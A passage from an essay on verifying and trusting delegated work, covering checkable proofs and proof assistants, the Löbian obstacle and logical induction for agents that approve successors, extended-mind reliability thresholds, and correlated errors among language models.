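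The method therefore suits computations that many processors could share and finish quickly. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes only 20 layers. Squaring a number a million times takes far more because each step needs the previous result, so the client may save no work. The layers must also follow a regular pattern, because reading a plan of the whole computation would take the client too long.

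For years such methods were useful only in theory. According to Walfish and Blumberg, some early schemes would have taken thousands of years to run. By their 2015 survey, researchers had made them up to a trillion times faster. For certain kinds of computation, the supplier then did only 10 to 100 times as much work with the proof as without it.

### The four-colour theorem and the trusted kernel

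A mathematical proof is also a kind of certificate, since readers can often follow a proof they could not have found. But nobody could follow all of Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of them could occur in such a map.

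The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but no one had surveyed the computer's part of the four-color proof. He therefore thought mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on the basis of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs, but later he sometimes writes only that he has verified a result himself. His colleagues cannot always reconstruct the argument, but they accept the result anyway and give "Simon says" as the reason. Tymoczko saw no formal difference between this and an appeal to a computer, although people do have evidence that computers are reliable.

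His objection is fair, but it applies to more than computers. Group theorists took parts of their classification on trust from one another. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the part of the four-colour proof that people were supposed to check by hand, and gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had ever verified all of it. They wrote a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer.

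In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of their proof in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small program inside Coq, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Gonthier also proved that his own programs did what the argument required, rather than just rerunning the old ones. The kernel checked this proof too.

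His work answers much of Tymoczko's objection, because mathematicians now have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it instead of the special-purpose programs and the people who checked the rest by hand. A kernel is short enough for experts to study, and many other projects test it. Mathematicians must still make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. The proof is also still too long for anyone to survey, and whether anyone understands it is a separate question. If Simon submitted his proofs to a kernel, mathematicians would no longer have to rely on his reputation.

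### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

For a long time few people used proof assistants, because spelling out every step took so much work. AI systems now do most of that work. In September 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that people no longer need to write code for the proof assistant Lean themselves. He noted that Anthropic's formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before had "hardly caused a stir". He also noticed mathematicians using Lean to establish that they had proved a result before writing an account that others could follow.

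In November two companies published machine-checked proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. In larger tables the two formulas also differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that with the best known method of adding and multiplying, the work for a permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no method of this kind could calculate permanents quickly, which mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

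An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the first proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and formalized the proof in Lean. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the paper is 70 pages long and the Lean version about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI published a proof by a different route less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean's kernel checks such a proof exactly as it would check one by Valiant, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the model.

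Proof assistants can also show that software behaves as it should. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and in some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Until recently, this was slow work for experts, who spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

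### Someone must understand the specification

A check can only show that a result meets its specification. One proof in the Anthropic and Theorem project shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is no longer than a set size. It doesn't show that the programs calculate the right answer, or that they are safe with longer inputs. Users who hear only that the library has been "verified" could easily expect more. Similarly, a proof that a rented computer ran a diagnostic program correctly doesn't show that the diagnosis is right.

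In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement of the theorem, including its definitions. As 凤凰网 points out, Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one in the paper, so someone has to read the definitions and make sure no condition is missing. This takes far less work than reading 73,000 lines, but it requires knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's published proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also came with a Lean version. It covered less than the company's first announcement had suggested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

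Calling a proof "machine-verified" is not enough to establish its result. P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly *solve* every problem whose solutions they can quickly *check*. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) presents a proof that they can, and Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* presents a machine-verified proof that they cannot. At least one of them therefore does not prove what its title states, even if Lean's kernel accepts every line. Mintpath's package also relies on two axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The package describes them as classical results, but the reader has to check that they are true and correctly written.

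### Is checking always easier than finding?

P versus NP is still open, so nobody has proved that checking is easier than finding in general. A salesman who wants to visit 50 cities and travel less than 10,000 kilometres can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a quick method that always finds such a route when there is one. If P equals NP, quick methods exist both for this problem and for finding any proof short enough to write down. Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that if a machine could find a proof in a number of steps not much greater than the proof's length, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

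Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but in June Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that the field did not have "a viable approach" to proving it. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether they do. Naru News explains that it concerns methods that only add and multiply, whereas ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts.

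Clients can delegate work and check the result without knowing whether P equals NP. A client that delegates a matrix product already knows how to compute it and only wants to avoid doing so. Even if P equals NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for harder problems might be unknown, or too slow to use in practice.

A proof that P and NP differ would not provide a certificate for every answer. If a supplier tells the salesman that no route is shorter than 10,000 kilometres, it has no single route to show him, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work in every such case. He may therefore be unable to tell whether the supplier is right or just stopped looking.

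### Judgements that have no certificate

Many results have no specification precise enough to check them against. A doctor cannot prove with a calculation that her reading of a scan is right, and a research proposal does not come with a proof that it is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It had models choose between the proposals in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with expert labels.

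The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55. The researchers estimated that humans would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, and would match at least 55 labels about once in 25 attempts. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026).

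The rerun took place in the same month that AI systems produced the machine-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, so the ability to produce checkable work does not seem to come with good judgement about proposals. This evidence is limited because the labels are themselves opinions. The estimate of 77% suggests that people would often disagree with the experts, and a model that disagrees with a label might occasionally be right. It is also hard to build a test with a reliable answer key when there is no certificate.

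*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that agents delegate a task only if they can verify the outcome precisely. For harder tasks, whose results are too subjective or resource-intensive to check, it suggests splitting the task into smaller and smaller parts until available methods, such as formal proofs or automated tests, can check each one.

Checking a result part by part works when the parts together cover everything the client wants. A sorted list is correct if its items are in order and none is missing, and a client can check each condition separately. A research proposal is harder to split. A client could confirm that the works it cites exist, that its code runs and that its budget adds up, but would still have to judge whether the question is worth asking. Wentworth's argument about ignorant clients also suggests that someone who does not know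 the subject may not notice which checks are missing.

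## Can an agent trust a reasoner stronger than itself?

Sometimes an agent cannot check a stronger reasoner's results one at a time and has to approve the reasoner as a whole. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would play. If they could have worked that out, they would have been as good at chess as the machine. They relied instead on knowing how it searched through possible games. The encyclopaedia entry *Vingean reflection* explains that this gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and would be effective at it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone in their position can become surer of who will win while becoming less sure of the next move.

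An agent cannot predict the particular thoughts of a smarter reasoner, so it has to judge that reasoner by general facts about how it thinks. The smarter reasoner may be a helper or a later version of the agent itself. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The Bayesian theory of delegation leaves this problem out, because an ideal Bayesian that knew a chess program's code would also know its moves. Some researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares admit that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They chose proofs because they knew of no better formal model of reasoning about another agent in general terms.

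### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A clever but not fully trusted *suggester* proposes an action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as some safe default, such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

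For ordinary actions, this works like any other certificate. The proofs use a theory T, a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). As long as T proves nothing false, the agent never does worse than its default.

Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design but a better suggester. The agent cannot check the successor's proofs, because nobody has written them yet. It has to reason in general terms:

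1. The successor's code ensures that it will take either its own default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's, so the agent can safely make the replacement.

The agent's designers used step 2 when they decided the design was safe. But the agent acts only on what T proves, so T would have to prove step 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that T cannot prove it, and called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

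### Löb's theorem

The obstacle takes its name from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any theory T that includes basic arithmetic, and any statement φ:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove that it is reliable about φ only if it can already prove φ, which makes the proof of reliability unnecessary.

The simplest case is a false statement, such as 0 = 1. "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result from 0 = 1 to every statement that T cannot prove.

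The proof uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then φ."

1. Suppose T proves S. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so T also proves that it proves S. Putting this together with S, T proves φ. All this reasoning can take place within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together these give "if T proves S, then φ", which is S itself. So T proves S.
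3. T therefore also proves that it proves S, and with S this gives φ.

In the agent's case, φ is the statement "this action is at least as good as the default". If T proved step 2 of the agent's argument for every action, it would also prove that every action, however disastrous, is at least as good as doing nothing.

The proof relies on only a few properties of "T proves", and many models of knowledge share them. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, philosophy and computer science become inconsistent once agents can consider self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

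### Why each successor gets a weaker theory

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory than its own. Call ZFC T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove step 2 for a successor that uses T₆, and that successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the successor has only ZFC and cannot approve another.

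A weaker theory in the chain cannot prove that a stronger one is always right. T₇ proves everything that T₆ proves, so if T₆ could prove that T₇ is always right, it could also prove that it is always right itself, which Löb's theorem rules out.

So an agent cannot trust a reasoner whose axioms are stronger than its own. But it could still approve a more intelligent successor with weaker axioms, even one that might find in a minute a proof the agent would not find in a century. Few practical decisions seem to depend on the axioms the successor gives up, apart from decisions about further successors.

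Fallenstein found a way to continue the chain for ever, using an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. This class includes any claim that something checkable holds at every time, such as the claim that, for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. Nik Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that in other constructions of this kind, no successor's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

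These agents still cannot approve an exact copy of themselves. The workshop summary *Vingean Reflection* describes the odd result that such an agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

### The button that nobody presses

Adding the missing step to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what can go wrong, which they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

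An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent from putting off action forever, and a good solution must keep that protection while letting the agent approve safe successors. Herreshoff's first infinite chain of theories did not meet this requirement, but a later version did.

The argument about the button works without formal proofs, as long as the agent trusts its later self enough. One remedy is to make the agent value an early press slightly more than a late one. A participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thinks this would probably work, but doubts that we should want it in general. An agent that discounts the future enough would value a wonderful civilisation that lasts a very long time and then dies almost as much as one that lasts for ever.

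An agent that learned from its own record would have another defence. After a thousand days without pressing the button, it would have good evidence that "I will do it later" is false.

### An unknown number of steps, and an old notebook

*Parametric polymorphism* lets every successor keep the same theory, which contains a number κ of unspecified value. The agent must prove that its actions are safe for the next κ steps. By the time the successor acts, only κ − 1 of those steps remain, so the agent needs the successor's conclusions to hold only for that long. Löb's theorem does not rule out this slightly weaker form of trust. Because the agent cannot prove that κ is below any particular number, it never reaches a last replacement. The method also avoids the procrastination paradox.

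The drawback is that the agent trusts its copies only about the future. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself make the same decision. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved to be safe, yet it cannot save itself work by taking the same action.

One commenter thought the agent was right not to imitate the copy. Otherwise, if someone told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, it could conclude that the action must be safe and take it, whatever the action was. Some version of the agent has to have worked out that the action is safe, just as someone in Hardwig's chain of people vouching for one another has to have done the reasoning.

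Most of these agents cannot trust their own notes. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it has no general way to infer the theorem itself from that conclusion. Nguyen, by contrast, can rely on his case against Hegel even though he has forgotten it.

Weaver proposed that an agent should be willing to act on "I can prove that φ is provable" as it would on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but not the problem of the copy or the original obstacle. Delegating actions to a second agent is harder, because the first has to approve whatever the second does. Weaver therefore suggests letting the second agent only think, while the first keeps the power to act. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean that it isn't allowed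 to change some parts of its code.

### Trust in the form of prices

Agents that reason with probabilities do not need to prove that they are always right. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, as long as it knows those probabilities only approximately. But nobody could run this system on a real computer, and Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form.

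*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) defines Garrabrant induction, which prices mathematical claims in a market and is computable in principle. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the inductor uses the share's price as the claim's probability. The inductor must set prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

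Suppose a slow program will output 0, 1 or 2, and the prices of the three possibilities add up to $1.10. A trader can sell one share in each, pay out $1 when the program finishes, and keep 10 cents. If such chances kept coming up, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices for programs like this must approach a total of $1, even while the inductor cannot yet predict which output is right.

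The same reasoning gives the inductor trust in its later self. Suppose it would price a claim at only 60 cents on the supposition that the later price will be above 90 cents. A trader could buy at 60 cents, with a refund if the price does not rise that far, and sell for at least 90 cents if it does. To prevent this, the inductor must already take its later opinion into account. The *self-trust theorem* states this as follows:

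Eₙ[φ × I(later price of φ > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[I(later price of φ > p)]

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. I is 1 if the later price is clearly above p and 0 if it is not above p. The sign ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says more plainly that if the inductor learns it will later give a claim a probability above p, it gives the claim at least p now.

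This has almost the same form as total trust, which requires that a client who learns that the supplier expects a quantity to be at least t expect the same. Here the supplier is the inductor's later self, and the quantity is the truth value of φ. A similar theorem covers other quantities between 0 and 1. The later self is a stronger reasoner because it has had longer to think, and the inductor cannot predict its prices. The inductor expects only that claims it later prices at 90% will be true about 90% of the time. It never concludes that whatever it comes to believe is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

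The self-trust theorem has three limits that total trust does not:

- **It holds only in the long run.** Someone could ruin all of an inductor's prices on day 23 and it would still count as a logical inductor. An agent that has to approve a successor on a particular day gets no guarantee.
- **It makes an exception for borderline prices.** Consider the claim "the later price of this claim will be at most 50%". If the later price is above 50%, the claim is false, so nobody should trust the price. The inductor ends up pricing such claims very close to 50%. I rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p, so these cases count for almost nothing.
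- **It covers only the inductor's own later self.** An inductor could learn from experience to rely on a different kind of reasoner, but the theorem does not promise that it will.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises a similar hope for a "heuristic estimator", a method that would revise its estimates in response to arguments short of proof. If it trusted itself, learning that a good argument *exists* would change its estimate before anyone showed it the argument. Hardwig's B likewise learns that A has good reasons without having seen them. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out an estimator that trusts itself in this way, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

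### Would the agent rather change its successor?

An agent may accept its later self's beliefs but still not want to let that later self act. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent never wants to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Demski et al. hope that results about tiling will eventually also show when people can trust an AI system and how to build one that does not interfere with people's choices.

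Their agents maximise expected payoff and choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In their first theorem, the agent picks a single plan that covers every situation. It gains nothing by modifying itself, because the plan already includes anything a modification could achieve. They find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a decision it has not yet made.

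In a later theorem, the agent decides one situation at a time. It does not know what it will choose in other situations, only that it will follow the same rule. Several assumptions then ensure that it never prefers to modify itself. The most demanding, called "Faith in Joint Argmax", is roughly that the agent expects "whatever I choose" to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice it can name now. This rules out cases where, for example, the agent expects a payoff of 8 from a particular chess move but only 7 from leaving the choice to its later self, which might miscalculate. In such a case, the agent would want to force that move now.

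They admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and that it therefore nearly assumes away the problem. They also allow only modifications that fix a single later choice.

A follow-up draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the strongest assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most some amount, no modification will look better than leaving itself alone by more than that amount. The average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but a small average error can still include one disastrous choice. To guarantee the best results without assumptions about how its decisions interact, the agent must also keep exploring, which is dangerous when exploring means permanently changing itself. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn how good permanent changes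 are, because it never sees all of their consequences.

### Relying on results instead of proofs

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, but Deep Blue's programmers did not need such a proof, and neither do people who trust their own judgement. For AI systems that improve themselves, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) abandons full certification in favour of approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

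Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on both approaches. His Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, and Fallenstein and Soares showed that it runs into the Löbian obstacle. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes a more recent system he helped develop, which relies on test results. In such systems, AI coding agents edit their own code, producing a family tree of new versions. Earlier systems built on the versions that scored best on programming tests. But Wang and colleagues found that a version's score is a poor guide to how much it can go on improving itself, so they look at how well its descendants perform.

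Small risks also add up. If an agent is 99.9% sure that each rewrite is safe, and the risks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely. This is a good reason to want proofs for changes that matter. For example, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can still prove things about the whole system.

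Löb's theorem does not prevent a client from accepting a stronger reasoner's proofs as long as the checker and its theory stay the same. The client then accepts one finished proof of one stated property at a time, as a proof assistant's kernel does, and needs no view about proofs in general. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, similarly asks how much the Löbian obstacle matters if part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI becomes very capable in other ways. However, the fixed part never improves, and the client has to be there to check each change. If the client also delegates the checking, the obstacle returns, because the client must then approve proofs that nobody has written yet.

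## How reliable must an outside source be?

Most people who use a tool look things up and act on what they find, much as they act on their own memories. They do not check each result or prove that the tool is sound.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Four features of the case support this:

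- Otto always has the notebook, and rarely acts without consulting it when it might help.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They are less sure that belief requires the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

The list works well as a set of requirements for using a tool without checking it, whether or not the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Otto can safely endorse an entry automatically because he already considered it when he wrote it. A chatbot can meet the first three conditions, but its user has usually never seen the answer before. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place work with generative AI somewhere between creating a thing by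 one's own intention and extending one's thinking into the world.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that other people can get at a notebook much more easily than at a memory, so its owner has to stay on guard in a way that Inga does not. Clark and Chalmers had already replied to this kind of worry by saying that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, or she might drink too much, but the mere possibility does not mean that she has no belief. That seems a fair answer about belief, but Otto still has to know how often tampering happens, and people may not notice it. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident it had been there all along. Clark told the magazine that he was also concerned about power cuts and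 cyberattacks, which could suddenly cut people off from the online services they think with.

None of the four conditions requires the notebook to be right. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook meets every condition, but he walks to the wrong street. The conditions describe when people will use a tool without checking it, but whether they should depends on how often it is right and how serious a mistake would be.

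### The break-even point

Suppose a supplier does a task correctly with probability p. Success is worth V to the client, failure costs L, and delegating costs c. If the client can get u by doing the task itself, it should delegate when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > u, which is the same as p > (u + c + L) ÷ (V + L).

With V = 10, L = 90, c = 1 and u = 4, the supplier must be right more than 95% of the time. Even if the client could not do the task at all, so that u = 0, the threshold would only fall to 91%. The size of the loss from failure matters far more. If Otto gains 10 by finding the museum, loses 2 by walking to the wrong street, and has no other way to find it, he should follow the notebook even if it is right only one time in five. The same notebook could be reliable enough for addresses but much too unreliable for doses of medicine.

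Checking lowers the threshold. Suppose a check costs 1, catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct result. The thresholds for the task with V = 10 and L = 90 are then as follows:

| What the client does | How often the supplier must be right |
|---|---|
| Uses the result unchecked | 95% |
| Checks it, and gets nothing if the check fails | 79% |
| Checks it, and does the task itself if the check fails | 74% |
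| Checks a certificate that exposes every error, also at a cost of 1, and does the task itself if the check fails | 33% |

The client can also use these figures to decide when to stop checking. If the client gets nothing when a check fails, checking gains 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average for each error the supplier makes, so it is worthwhile only if the supplier errs more than once in 81 uses. Once the supplier is right more than about 98.8% of the time, automatic endorsement is better.

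All this assumes that the client knows p. A supplier that is right 95% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting 59 tasks right in a row, so 59 straight successes are reasonable evidence that a supplier is more reliable than that. Equally strong evidence that it is right more than 99.9% of the time would require about 3,000 straight successes. The trials must also resemble the tasks the client will delegate, and the client must be able to recognise a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

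### A hundred steps in a row

A supplier's errors add up over many steps. If each step is 99% reliable and any error ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To reach 95% over the whole chain, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts, and the client would need nearly 6,000 trials without an error to be reasonably sure that a step is this reliable.

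This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them along the way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions whether errors in language models accumulate this way, and focuses on a few key points in a model's reasoning. If different attempts at a problem go wrong at different points, the model can try several times and give its most common answer. One method of this kind raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

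### When a majority vote helps

Three independent sources that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If three sources each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, following the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But suppose half of each source's errors are shared, so that all three fail together in 5% of cases and otherwise err separately. The majority is then right only about 94% of the time, and adding more sources of the same kind can never raise this above 95%. Errors that several sources make together are called *correlated failure*.

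For N sources, each right with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that are right:

p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between whether one source is right and whether another is. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but otherwise it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated sources therefore give the same variance as only about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

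*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how independent nine language models were when they judged 1,000 items as a panel. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of those 51 cases, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

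### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before language models, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote on the outputs. They usually assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

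Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. The programmers made these errors without talking to one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

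The students' lack of professional experience may not fully explain the shared faults, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several with others. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such faults. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. The question has become practical again because, as the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, AI can write extra versions cheaply.

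### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades other models therefore tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

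Shared errors also make second opinions less useful to the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked people at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, so error may not account for the full 20%.

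Voting can even do worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

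Choosing between sources' answers cannot help if every source is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no vote among them could be right more than 94.8% of the time. This rate of shared failure was about twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, although it rests on only 17 problems. A client who measures only how often two sources err together may therefore underestimate how often all of them do.

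An obvious remedy is to choose sources that differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% + 9% × ρ of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one comparison, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. At 10% error rates, that would cut shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing each model's own error rate from 10% to 8% would have about the same effect. In the actual data, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading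 the models' judgements but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Clients can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But this check misses errors when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, such as answering that 61 is larger and not smaller.

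Choosing models for diversity helps somewhat when they are equally capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for their differences with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On that test, the diverse groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers because they more often failed to reach a majority.

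### Agents that can see one another's work

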